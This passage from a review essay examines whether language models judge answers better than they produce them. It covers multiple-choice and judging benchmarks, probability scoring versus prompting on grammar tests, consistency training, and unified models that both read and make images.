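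The models chose better when the wrong answers were easier to rule out. On trivia, the researchers replaced the wrong answers with right answers to other questions, and the models then did much better than random picking. On math problems, the researchers multiplied or divided the wrong answers by 100, and every model tested improved. The models could evidently do the task, but had trouble rejecting mistakes they found plausible.

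Jiang and colleagues suggest that the training objective is partly responsible. Most language models learn to predict the next token, which resembles writing more than judging. Two models that learned partly by filling in missing passages, Flan-T5-XXL and Flan-UL2, scored 4 to 6 points higher when choosing answers than when writing them on trivia and truthfulness questions. This comparison is useful because West and colleagues had proposed a similar explanation without testing it, but the two models also differ from the others in their training data. On trivia, choosing raised Flan-UL2's score from 52.7% to 56.9%, and that of LLaMA-2 70B, an ordinary next-token model, from 53.2% to 56.4%. The one-point difference between these gains is weak evidence about training objectives.

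They also examined tasks on which earlier researchers had reported that models improve their work by criticizing and revising it. When a model had to write sentences containing certain keywords, it often just lengthened its previous sentence, which raised its score whether or not it had acted on the criticism. When asked to compare the original with the revision, the models preferred the revision 47% to 59% of the time, depending on the task.

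*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) takes another approach, combining several unreliable verifiers with a method called Weaver. In this paper, the "gap" is that a model produces a right answer somewhere among its many attempts but the verifier fails to pick it out, which is almost the opposite of what Song and colleagues mean by the term. The researchers fitted curves of accuracy against the number of attempts. For an 8-billion-parameter model on college-level questions, the curve for producing at least one right answer levels off at 99%, compared with 84% for picking an answer with Weaver and 72% for taking the most common answer. These are extrapolations, and the 99% means little on multiple-choice questions, where enough guesses will eventually include the right option. On a harder set of questions, Weaver's curve levels off at 69%, below the 72% for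 a simpler combination of verifiers.

### Judging answers to very hard questions

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the clearest claim, in *UQ*, that the gap widens as models improve. They collected 500 questions that nobody had answered on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Without an answer key, they needed models to screen proposed answers before experts looked at them. They tested screening methods on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions with known answers. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 answered 20% of these correctly, but it judged other models' answers correctly 65% of the time. From o3-mini to o4-mini to o3, accuracy at judging rose faster than accuracy at answering.

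These figures are hard to interpret because most of the answers were wrong. The published rates imply that only about 65 of the 500 answers in the main comparison were right, so a judge that rejected every answer would have been right 87% of the time. No method that Nie and colleagues tried did better. The table separates the two kinds of verdict, using counts calculated from the published rates. The corrected score is the share of right answers accepted plus the share of wrong answers rejected, minus 1, so any judge that ignores the answers scores 0.

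| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Accuracy | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 0% | 100% | 87% | 0.00 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple prompt | 91% | 11% | 22% | 0.02 |
| o3-mini, simple prompt | 97% | 13% | 24% | 0.10 |
| o3, simple prompt | 78% | 55% | 58% | 0.34 |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated checks | 25% | 94% | 85% | 0.19 |

With the same simple prompt, o3 was a much better judge than o3-mini even after the correction. Its corrected score of 0.34 is higher than the 20% of questions it could answer. So o3 seems to have judged these questions better than it answered them, but by far less than the gap between 65% and 20%.

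The last row shows the method that worked best for screening. Both models checked each answer repeatedly for logic, facts and relevance to the question, and an answer passed only if both approved it. This method was worse than o3 alone at separating right answers from wrong ones, but 40% of the answers it accepted were right, compared with 21% for o3 alone. If experts' time is scarce, it is sensible to have them read the 40 accepted answers instead of all 500, although they would find only 16 of the 65 right ones.

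Nie and colleagues also report that the model that answers better is not always the better judge. With a simple prompt, o3 judged more accurately than Gemini 2.5 Pro despite answering fewer questions correctly. Their other example is less convincing. With repeated checks, 73% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts were right, compared with 34% of o3-mini's, although o3-mini answered better. But Claude rejected nearly every answer, including 84% of the right ones. After correcting for guessing, o3-mini scores higher than Claude, at about 0.19 compared with 0.02.

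Simple judges also favored their own answers and those of models from the same developer. Repeated checks by o3 largely removed this bias. Model rankings still varied between judges, so Nie and colleagues advise against building leaderboards from these judgments.

Screening was less effective on the unsolved questions. Of the 144 questions with an answer that passed, people were able to check 91 and confirmed only 10 as solved. The judge often failed to notice references to papers that don't exist.

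All these studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, and most of the models in the first two did not reason at length before answering. Reasoning models make the comparison harder because they often check and correct their work before answering. If checking is easier for them than writing solutions, their production scores will already include some of that advantage. Song and colleagues make a similar point about Llama 3.1, whose later training included a form of self-improvement.

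### Judging research proposals

Research ideas are harder still to judge, because no one knows whether a proposed project will work until someone tries it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, then revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher was strongly confident and scored one at least two points higher than the other.

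Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the other 18 were within the range expected from guessing. After correcting for guessing, the researchers score 0.54 and Fable 5 scores 0.20.

With only 92 pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about 10 points either way. If 19 models guessed independently, the best would score about 60% on average, so Fable 5's lead could be luck, though there is some evidence that it isn't. Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and from 46% to 58% when it rated one proposal at a time. No other model they tested this way improved in both formats.

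Each proposal responded to a question about a research problem. The instructions told judges not to focus on how well it answered that question, but the models did, especially when both proposals responded to the same question. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals responded to different questions, which implies that it agreed on only about four of the 18 pairs that shared a question. Across the models, removing the question from the prompt raised agreement on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points, or about three pairs. Swapping the order of two proposals could also shift a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

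It makes sense to be as cautious about the human figure as about the models' scores. Before discussion, and without selecting for confidence, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. They reached 77% on pairs that the benchmark's designers had chosen because the preference was clear. They had an average of six minutes per proposal before the discussions, and a reader of *TASTE* objected on LessWrong that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Nobody carried out the projects, so a model that disagreed with the researchers may sometimes have been right.

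Models also judge research poorly by default in other tests of this kind. *SoundnessBench* (2026) measures how well models can tell whether machine-learning proposals are sound. With a standard prompt, LLaMA-3.3-70B, an older model, accepted every sound proposal but flagged only 5% of the weak ones. When the prompt told it to be more aggressive, it flagged 56% of the weak proposals but accepted only 74% of the sound ones. Its corrected score rose from 0.05 to 0.30, so it was better at telling weak proposals from sound ones, as well as rejecting more of both. The model already had some of this ability but had not used it under the standard prompt.

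Training may improve models' judgment more than prompting does. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) found in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces* that eleven leading models did little better than chance at judging research pitches in management. Models they trained on journals' publication decisions did much better. This shows that language models can learn to predict what journals accept, which may not be the best research.

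Models' research proposals also trail human research. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with human papers published in 2026. The models took up many of the same problems and methods but rarely proposed the same concrete plans. In blind ratings, experts scored the models' proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success.

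Even so, a model could be better than researchers at producing methods that work and still be worse at judging proposals, because the two tasks provide different information. An AI agent that can run experiments can try many ideas, measure the results and keep the best one, so its initial judgment can be poor. Similarly, Song and colleagues used true solutions to filter a model's answers. Someone judging a written proposal has to predict the results without running anything, and in the benchmark of Baig and colleagues also has to predict what other researchers will think of the proposal.

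## The case that the gap comes from the test

Several of the gaps described above nearly vanish after a correction for guessing, and others grow or shrink depending on the wrong options offered. Some researchers suspect that gaps between test formats usually come from the tests themselves. They think a model has one body of knowledge, and each format adds unrelated difficulties, such as understanding an instruction or finding the expected wording. If so, a gap would show only that one question is harder to answer than another.

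### Asking a model about a sentence

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model has learned that "Every child has studied" is correct English and "Every child have studied" is not. The tester can ask the model which sentence is better, or compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. Hu and Levy (2023) compared these methods in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. They argue that asking tests an extra ability, because the model has to understand the question, apply its knowledge to a quoted sentence and report the result.

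They tested six models, three from the Flan-T5 family and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. In four experiments, the models predicted the last word of a sentence, chose the more plausible of two last words (such as "arrow" or "interview" after "The archer released the"), judged single sentences, and compared pairs of sentences. Probability scoring nearly always gave the best results. The less a question resembled next-word prediction, the weaker the correlation between the models' answers and the probabilities.

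Hu and Levy conclude that a model may have learned a rule of grammar even if it answers questions about that rule badly. They compare this to the distinction in linguistics between competence (what a speaker knows) and performance (what the speaker does on a given occasion). The linguist Roni Katzir rejects the distinction for language models. He argues that a person can recover from a slip given more time, but a model's behavior follows directly from what it has learned.

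Scoring each sentence separately made asking the model look less accurate than it could have. If a model says yes with a probability of 0.9 when asked whether the correct sentence is good English, and 0.8 when asked about the incorrect one, Hu and Levy's rule counts one right verdict and one wrong one. That gives a score of 50%, the same as guessing. A rule that compared the two probabilities would count the model as right, because yes was more likely for the correct sentence. Probability scoring already compared the two sentences with each other.

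### Why smaller models may suffer more

Psychologists who study children call these extra difficulties task demands. A toddler who can't act out a sentence with toys may still understand it. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) predicted that task demands would hurt weaker models more, just as they do younger children. They tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, none of them trained to follow instructions.

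Hu and Frank compared free response with probability scoring of a fixed set of answers on two kinds of reasoning problem. For word prediction and grammar, they compared asking the model with probability scoring. Free response and asking, the more demanding formats, generally gave lower scores, and the gap was smaller in larger models. This link with size was statistically significant for number patterns, word prediction and grammar, though only just for grammar (p = 0.046). They also tested one model, OLMo 7B, at ten points during its training, and its abilities showed up earlier in the less demanding formats.

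Guessing could produce part of this pattern, as it could in Davidson and colleagues' tests of facts. Hu and Frank measured the gap in odds, the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. If a model guesses between two options whenever it can't solve a problem, having the options makes its odds of success 11 times as high if it can solve 10% of the problems, but only about 2 times as high if it can solve 90%. This problem doesn't affect the grammar and word prediction results, because both grammar tests have a chance level of 50%, and for word prediction the researchers compared the probability of the right word directly.

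A less demanding test can also credit a model with an ability it lacks. In one problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. Probability scoring compared only these two answers. The smaller models gave the right answer a slightly higher probability than the tempting one, but they were much more likely to write something else. The larger models gave the tempting answer a much higher probability than the right one. It would be odd to conclude that the smaller models were better at reasoning.

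### Grammar tests on newer models

Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, repeated the grammar comparison in 101 languages with six families of models. They used about 121,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one inflection, such as "has" versus "have". The table shows the largest model in each family, before and after the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. Random guessing would score 50% throughout.

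| Model | Base: probabilities | Base: asked | Assistant: probabilities | Assistant: asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 81% | 55% | 79% | 57% |
| TinyAya (3.35B) | 77% | 55% | 75% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 (30B) | 80% | 71% | 78% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 84% | 73% | 79% | 74% |
| Qwen 3.5 (35B) | 83% | 82% | 82% | 80% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 86% | 84% | 76% | 82% |

Asking underestimates the two smallest models by a wide margin. In Qwen 3.5 and the base version of Gemma 4, the gap is only one or two points. Size can't fully explain the difference, because Qwen 3 is nearly as large as Qwen 3.5 but has a nine-point gap.

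The assistant version of Gemma 4 reverses the usual order, mainly because assistant training lowered its probability score by nine points. Chen and Jumelet scored sentences for the assistant models inside a chat format, where a sentence's probability depends partly on whether an assistant would say it. Base models' probabilities also depend on context, so they are not a neutral record of what the model knows. The base models' average rose from 82% to 84% when each sentence followed a line such as "This is a sentence in German", written in the language being tested.

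In the languages with the least text online, the base models scored only about 65% when tested by probability without that line. Adding the line helped most in these languages, and Chen and Jumelet take this as a sign that the models know more about these languages than the plain probabilities show.

Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, found a clearer case in which asking works better. He tested whether 17 models know where emphasis belongs. If someone asks who Phil gave a book to, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good answer and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is not. Every model beat chance under probability scoring, and the smaller models did better that way than when asked. But the larger Gemma 4 models did much better when he asked them to choose between the two sentences.

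Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely add emphasis without being asked, so both sentences are improbable and comparing them is unreliable. To test this, he replaced capitals and italics with random symbols, as in "$:#book#:$", which a model would be even less likely to write. Accuracy fell with both methods, but proportionally more with probability scoring. Probability scoring therefore penalizes anything a model would be unlikely to write, whether or not it is correct.

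*Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) examines a different kind of inference, such as reading "some" as "not all". It reports that nearly all models scored lower when measured by their probabilities than when asked directly, and that the two scores were sometimes uncorrelated.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) tested whether a model's answers match its own probabilities better than those of a similar model, as they should if asking were just a noisy way to read off the model's probabilities. Some of the questions asked which sentence the model would be more likely to produce. Asking models and measuring their probabilities both gave accurate results, but the paper found no sign that the answers reflected special access to the models' own probabilities. Pasternak suggests that the two methods may measure different abilities,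 loosely like producing and understanding language in people, in which case some gaps between the results reflect real differences in ability.

### Right answers that a model is unlikely to say

A question can also have several right answers, or several wordings of one answer, which share the available probability. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a person who wants to submerge himself in water and can choose a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup or a puddle. A model may put most of its probability on "bathtub", which isn't an option, leaving so little for "whirlpool bath" that "puddle" scores higher. Similarly, GPT-3 rated "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous country in North America, but rated "Canada" above "U.S. of A."

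Their correction divides the probability of an answer after the question by its probability after a neutral phrase:

score(answer) = P(answer | question) / P(answer | neutral phrase)

A rare phrase can then get the highest score if the question makes it much more likely than usual. The correction raised the largest GPT-3 model's score from 33% to 58% on one set of science questions, OpenBookQA, but lowered it from 74% to 63% on another, ARC-Easy. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that ARC-Easy favors stock phrases, which the correction penalizes.

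To test whether competition between wordings was lowering scores, Holtzman and colleagues reversed some questions about causes. Instead of comparing "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" as continuations of "The bar closed because", they compared how probable each made "the bar closed". The model then scores the same words both times, so different wordings can't compete. They conclude that competition was the main reason uncorrected scoring had done worse. Their published scores don't strongly support this, because reversing the questions raised uncorrected scores by only 0.7 points on average across eight models. The largest model's uncorrected score fell from 85.2% to 83.6%, though the correction had raised it to 89.2% on the original questions. The reversed questions may read less naturally, which could have hidden some of the gain.

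Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, calculated how much competing wordings could affect a model's answers. If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 is left for everything else. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the total would be 0.45, and "whirlpool bath" would still win. When the prompt listed the options and included two worked examples, competing wordings could have changed at most 5% of answers from models trained to follow instructions. Competing wordings can therefore distort probability scoring when the model doesn't see the options, but they explain little about ordinary multiple choice.

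### Comparing production with verification fairly

The same problem arises when researchers compare how likely a model is to give an answer with how likely it is to accept it. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both right, so a good verifier should accept both, but a good speaker will nearly always say "heart attack". In *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derived how these two likelihoods should relate for an ideal answerer.

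This answerer may be unsure which responses are right. It gives a probability to every possible way of dividing the responses into right and wrong ones. When asked for a right answer, it says only something it takes to be right, and when asked for a wrong answer, only something it takes to be wrong. For a response y, let

- V be the probability that y is right, which is also the probability of accepting y;
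- G be the probability of producing y when asked for a right answer;
- W be the probability of producing y when asked for a wrong answer;
- a be the average chance of choosing y when asked for a right answer, if y is right;
- b be the average chance of choosing y when asked for a wrong answer, if y is wrong.

To produce y as a right answer, the answerer has to take it to be right and then choose it over other right answers. The same reasoning applies to wrong answers, so

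G = V · a

W = (1 − V) · b

Dividing the first equation by the second and rearranging gives the theorem, which holds whenever V is strictly between 0 and 1:

V / (1 − V) = (G / W) · r, where r = b / a

The left side is the odds of accepting y. If r is 1, these odds equal the probability of producing y as a right answer divided by the probability of producing it as a wrong one.

Suppose a model asked for a noble gas says helium with a probability of 0.4 and the obscure element oganesson with a probability of 0.001. When asked for something that isn't a noble gas, it says helium with a probability of 0.004 and oganesson with a probability of 0.00001. Each answer is 100 times as likely after the first request as after the second, so if r is 1, the model should accept each with a probability of 100/101, or about 0.99. It can consistently accept both equally while being 400 times as likely to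 say helium as oganesson.

Rodriguez and colleagues assume that r is close to 1, because a common word is likely to come up as both a right answer and a wrong one. But r also depends on how many answers of each kind there are. Of the 118 known elements, 7 are noble gases, counting oganesson. If all elements came to mind equally easily, a would be about 1/7, b about 1/111 and r about 0.06. A ratio of 100 would correspond to an acceptance probability of about 0.86 instead of 0.99. Because r would be about the same for helium and oganesson, the theorem would still explain why the model should accept both equally. The theorem is less reliable for comparing answers to different questions, and Rodriguez and colleagues calculated their results separately for each question.

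### What remains after the correction

They applied two versions of the correction to existing models. One asks the model for a wrong answer, as in the theorem. The other uses the probability of the response when there is no question, much as Holtzman and colleagues had done. The table shows the correlation between how likely a model was to produce a response and how strongly it accepted that response, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

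| Task | No correction | Using a request for a wrong answer | Using no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (Gemma 2, 9B) | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Programming (Gemma 4, 31B) | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Naming members of a category (Gemma 2, 9B) | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

Some of the apparent disagreement came from wording. The best correction raised the correlation substantially for instructions and categories but hardly at all for programming, where one version made it worse. Even the corrected correlations are far from 1. The remaining disagreement is presumably real in part, but some of it may come from the correction itself, since developers don't train models to give wrong answers on request and nobody can measure r directly.

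### Training models to agree with themselves

Other researchers study only answers that a model has given, so rare wordings matter less. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) reports that in September 2023 ChatGPT said that 7 + 8 is 15, but answered "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15.

Their measure, generator-validator consistency, is the share of cases in which a model's judgment of its answer matches what it was trying to produce. A model that approved everything would look perfectly consistent if it judged only its attempts at right answers. So on some tasks Li and colleagues also asked for wrong answers, and on others they had the model choose between its own answer and an alternative, shown in random order. Random judging would score 50%. GPT-4 averaged 76%, or 0.52 after correcting for guessing, with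 scores ranging from 95% on trivia to 52% on staying in character.

Low consistency can mean that a model judged well but produced badly. In one of their examples, a model had to write about the benefits of the right to bear arms as a gun control advocate would. It mistakenly wrote in favor of that right, then correctly judged that a supporter of the right was the more likely author.

To make models more consistent, Li and colleagues trained Alpaca-30B, an open model, only on its own answers and judgments that agreed with each other, without using an answer key. Consistency rose from 65% to 94% over three rounds. After two rounds, the average score across the six tasks had risen from 64% to 77% for production and from 80% to 88% for judging. But on trivia, production rose only from 66% to 67%, while consistency rose from 80% to 97%. The training made the model's answers and judgments agree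 without adding much factual knowledge.

Agreement can also stay high or rise while accuracy falls. In the third round, production on one of the arithmetic tasks fell from 63% to 48%, while consistency stayed at 97%. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, trained models to rank all candidate answers, including unlikely ones, the same way in production and verification. The correlation between the two rose by 0.32 on average. For Gemma 2 2B on trivia, it rose from 0.19 to 0.57, but the share of right answers that the model accepted fell from 64% to 40%, and the share whose first token was among its 100 most probable fell from 89% to 45%. The Llama models they tested had no such collapse in production.

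RankAlign does not correct for wording. In one example, Gemma 2 classifies a poodle as a mammal but is fairly unlikely to continue "A poodle is a kind of" with "mammal". That isn't much of a contradiction, since "dog" is the more natural word. The theorem was a response to this problem, and the 2026 paper pairs it with FLORA, a new method that trains production to follow verification after correcting for wording. FLORA also uses some labeled right and wrong answers.

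With the better of two versions of FLORA, the correlations reached 0.63 for instructions, 0.76 for programming and 0.74 for categories. In production, the chance that a right response outranked a wrong one also rose, from 78% to 85% for instructions, from 73% to 94% for programming and from 81% to 93% for categories. Verification did not get worse. But the researchers ranked fixed lists of responses and did not test whether the models' own best answers improved.

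To measure the wording correction's effect, the researchers left it out of the training but still used it for scoring. The correlation fell by only 0.02 for instructions and 0.01 for categories, so most of the gain in agreement there came from other parts of the training. But the correction accounts for nearly all of the improvement in ranking responses to instructions, since training without it raised that score only from 78.2% to 78.5%. For programming, leaving it out lowered the correlation by 0.16 and the ranking score from 94% to 88%. However, the researchers had put the variable names in all the correct programs in capitals, to create answers that were right but unusual. The paper doesn't mention doing the same to the wrong programs. If they were left unchanged, a model could learn during training that capitals mean a program is correct, and would then do well on the test by spotting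 capitals.

If a gap that training closes were only an artifact of wording or scoring, rescoring the same model's responses would remove it. A gap that remains after rescoring and closes with training was probably a feature of the untrained model, though it may have been a shallow one. Alpaca improved at several tasks without an answer key, so it must already have had some of the ability it needed. It may also have just learned what the instructions meant. Hu and Frank call that kind of difficulty a task demand. Trivia is a better test of whether training adds knowledge, and production hardly improved on it.

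### Confident answers that a model then rejects

Competing wordings can explain why a model gives a right answer a low probability, but not why it gives a wrong answer a high probability and then rejects it. In the theorem, G = V · a and a is at most 1, so the ideal answerer's probability of producing an answer is never higher than its probability of accepting it, whatever the value of r.

This allows for some apparent contradictions. One example is the small model that gave Sydney a probability of 0.45 as the capital of Australia and Canberra 0.30. Since a country normally has one capital, a consistent model would also give "yes" a probability of 0.45 when asked whether Sydney is the capital. If the software always picks the likeliest token, the model will name Sydney as the capital but answer "no" to that question, because the software turns its uncertainty into two definite answers.

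A model that answers "Sydney" in 90 of 100 random samples but accepts that answer in only 20 of 100 would be inconsistent however the questions were worded. Published examples seldom include the numbers needed to identify this kind of inconsistency. *RankAlign* reports that Gemma 2's most likely continuation of "Olives are a kind of" was "fruit", but the model answered no when asked whether olives are fruit. The most likely word can have a probability well below one half, and the model may also have interpreted "fruit" in the botanical sense in one question and the culinary sense in the other. GPT-4o's choice of "soft" to rhyme with "out", which it then rejected, is harder to explain away, but Mancoridis and colleagues don't report how often it made that choice.

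Someone who blames the test could reply that finding a rhyme while writing a poem is itself a task demand. Hu and Frank acknowledge that their notion of a task demand is informal. If it includes finding the answer, every gap comes from the test by definition, and we learn nothing about models from the claim. The claim is most informative when the demand is separate from the ability and a tester can remove it, as Pasternak did by showing models emphasis that they would rarely have written themselves.

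## Models that both read and make images

Unified multimodal models can answer questions about images and make images, so they allow a more direct comparison than the 2023 tests that paired Midjourney with CLIP. Combining the two abilities in one model lets some knowledge pass between them, but less than one would expect if both used the same store of facts.

### How the models are built

Some unified models, such as Emu3 and Janus-Pro, use one network for both text and images. Software turns an image into a sequence of tokens, and the network predicts these tokens the same way it predicts words. Other models, such as OmniGen2 and UniWorld-V1, join a language model to a separate image generator, usually a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. The language model reads the prompt and passes a numerical summary of it to the generator.

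Bagel, an open model that appears in most of the studies below, falls in between. Each of its 28 layers has one set of weights for text and for reading images, and another set only for making images. Bagel uses both sets to make an image but only the first to answer a question.

These designs affect how much knowledge the two abilities can share. UniWorld-V1's developers left the language model's weights unchanged, so whatever it knows has to reach the image generator through the summary. *GIR-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this link an information bottleneck. A single network avoids that bottleneck, but it may still encode the images it reads differently from the images it makes. Many designs do this because reading an image depends mostly on its general meaning, while making one requires much more visual detail (*What Generation Knows*, 2026).

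### The same question in words and pictures

*Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced GapEval, a set of 646 questions that a model can answer either in words or with a picture. One question is which animal cancer researchers commonly use because of its genetic similarity to humans. In the image version, the model has to draw that animal without being told its name. Each model answered every question ten times in each format, and GPT-5 mini marked the answers right or wrong.

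GapEval calls the text answers "understanding" and the pictures "generation". But a model that answers "mouse" without seeing any options is also producing an answer, so on questions like this one, GapEval compares two kinds of production.

| Model | World knowledge: text | World knowledge: image | World knowledge: both right | Following instructions: text | Following instructions: image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
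| Bagel | 88% | 59% | 52% | 59% | 76% |
| OmniGen2 | 86% | 36% | 30% | 10% | 56% |
| UniWorld-V1 | 93% | 93% | 88% | 62% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 95% | 63% | 59% | 73% | 78% |
| GPT entry | 96% | 68% | 67% | 96% | 90% |

On world knowledge, every model in the table except UniWorld-V1 did much better in text than in images. UniWorld-V1's 93% for images is surprising because it is 25 points above the GPT entry, yet on *GIR-Bench*, where models drew 300 animals, plants and places from descriptions, GPT-Image-1 scored 0.69 and UniWorld-V1 only 0.30. Wang and colleagues attribute UniWorld-V1's small gap to its design, but I would want to see the result repeated before accepting that explanation.

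The order reverses when the task is to follow an instruction about a picture, such as removing a fruit knife from a kitchen scene, and Bagel, OmniGen2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image all did better with images than with text. In the text version, the model has to describe the scene as it would look without the knife, and one of the wrong answers described the original picture with the knife still in it. Developers train many of these models to edit images, so they may well have had less training in describing an imaginary edit. OmniGen2's 10% score in text probably reflects how it interpreted the request more than what it could see.

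If missing knowledge caused most of the wrong pictures, a model should draw the right thing much more often when it answers correctly in text. Bagel's published rates imply that it drew the right thing for 59% of the world knowledge questions it answered correctly in text, and for 53% of those it answered incorrectly. The 53% is based on only about 17 questions, so the true difference could be larger. Still, about 87% of Bagel's wrong pictures were for questions it answered correctly in text.

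### What the gap score measures

Wang and colleagues also give each model a gap score from 0 to 100. It draws on item response theory, which exam designers use to separate the ability of test-takers from the difficulty of questions. Each model has a text ability and an image ability, θ, and each format has a difficulty, β. The chance of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β)))

On this scale, a rise in accuracy from 50% to 60% is about as large as a rise from 90% to 93%, because both multiply the odds of success by about 1.5. In percentage points, the first rise is more than three times as large.

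The score then takes the size of the difference between the two abilities and adjusts it. If s is the share of questions that the model gets right in both formats and f is the share it gets wrong in both, the published formulas simplify to

D = |θ_text − θ_image| · exp(2(f − s))

gap = 100 · D / (1 + D)

The adjustment lowers a model's gap score when it succeeds in both formats and raises it when it fails in both. This can affect the score more than the difference in ability does. Suppose two models each have abilities that differ by 2. If the first fails in both formats on 97% of questions and never succeeds in both, its gap score is 93. If the second succeeds in both on 88% and fails in both on 2%, its score is 26.

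A high gap score can therefore mean that a model does badly in both text and images. Emu3.5 answered 3% of the counting questions correctly in text and none with pictures, and its gap score was 93. The score also doesn't show whether text or images did better. Bagel's gap score was 57 on both world knowledge, where text was 30 points ahead, and following instructions, where images were 17 points ahead.

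Another weakness is that the method uses one difficulty for each format instead of one for each question, so it can't show whether a model failed because particular questions were hard. The formulas also don't fix the difference between the two difficulties. Adding the same amount to the text difficulty, every model's text ability and the average of those abilities would change the gaps but none of the predicted accuracies. The accuracies themselves and the share of questions right in both formats are easier to interpret.

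### Knowing the answer and drawing it

A model can know that the answer to a question is a mouse and still draw the mouse badly. Bagel could answer 88% of the world-knowledge questions in words, but when it had to draw the answers, it scored about the same as the image generators FLUX.1-dev (57%) and Qwen-Image (58%). Its ability to answer in words seems to have given its pictures little advantage.

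Marking is another source of error. GPT-5 mini's marks agreed with people's on 92% of 200 samples, leaving 16 disagreements. If half the samples were pictures and all 16 disagreements were good pictures it had rejected, correcting them would raise the image scores by about 16 points. That is roughly half of Bagel's gap on world knowledge, so marking errors alone are unlikely to explain the gap.

Some text questions are also not equivalent to their paired image prompts. One text question asks what happens to the water in a U-shaped tube when wind lowers the air pressure on the right. The image prompt includes the answer, that the water rises on the right, so it tests only whether the model can draw this. In the question about cancer research, the judge rejected "rats" as a text answer, but a drawing of a rat might well pass for a mouse.

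The GPT entry has a more basic problem, because a caption in the paper indicates that GPT-5 mini wrote its text answers and GPT-Image-1 made its pictures. Its scores of 96% and 68% therefore come from two systems, as in the 2023 tests, and can't show whether one model can use the same knowledge in both text and pictures.

### Giving the model the answer first

Naming the object in the prompt helps separate knowledge from drawing skill. *WISE* (Niu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 image models on 1,000 indirect prompts, such as one for a plant that people often give on Mother's Day. GPT-4o then rewrote the prompts to be direct, changing this one to "Carnation". Bagel's score, on a scale from 0 to 1 that mostly measures whether the picture matches the prompt, rose from 0.52 to 0.73 with the direct prompts. Bagel scored 0.70 on the original prompts when it reasoned in writing before drawing.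 It could evidently work out much of what it needed, but often failed to do so when it drew immediately.

Direct prompts also helped Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which only makes images, raising its score from 0.46 to 0.72. But in a further analysis with a different judge, 60% of the difficult prompts stayed difficult after rewriting. The figure was 43% for cultural knowledge and 85% for physics, where the task requires knowledge of what a process looks like as well as what it is called.

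Shi, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *RealUnify*, had models solve a problem in text and then draw an image based on their answer. Bagel's overall score rose from 33% to 48%, and its score on world knowledge rose from 46% to 74%. Human graders found a similar overall improvement, from 32% to 44%. But nine of the ten other models that took both versions of the test gained less than four points.

Shi and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro write the answers and GPT-Image-1 draw from them. This pair scored 73%, compared with 63% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the best unified model. A unified model's success when it answers first and then draws is therefore weak evidence of shared knowledge, since two separate systems can do the same by passing text between them. All eight models that could make a picture before answering a question about an image scored lower on average when they had to do so than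 when they answered directly.

A model can write the correct answer and still draw the wrong picture. In one *GIR-Bench* example, Bagel had to draw a phrase that the prompt only described. Bagel correctly identified the phrase as "I Have a Dream" in its written reasoning, but the picture didn't show it. When Li and colleagues entered Bagel's own expanded prompt as a new request, the phrase appeared.

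*Uni-MMMU* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures a similar problem by asking models to predict the result of a scientific process, such as a chemical reaction, both in words and as an image. Bagel scored 57% in words and 28% in images, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 80% and 44%. A combination of two systems, GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's image generator, scored 91% and 62%.

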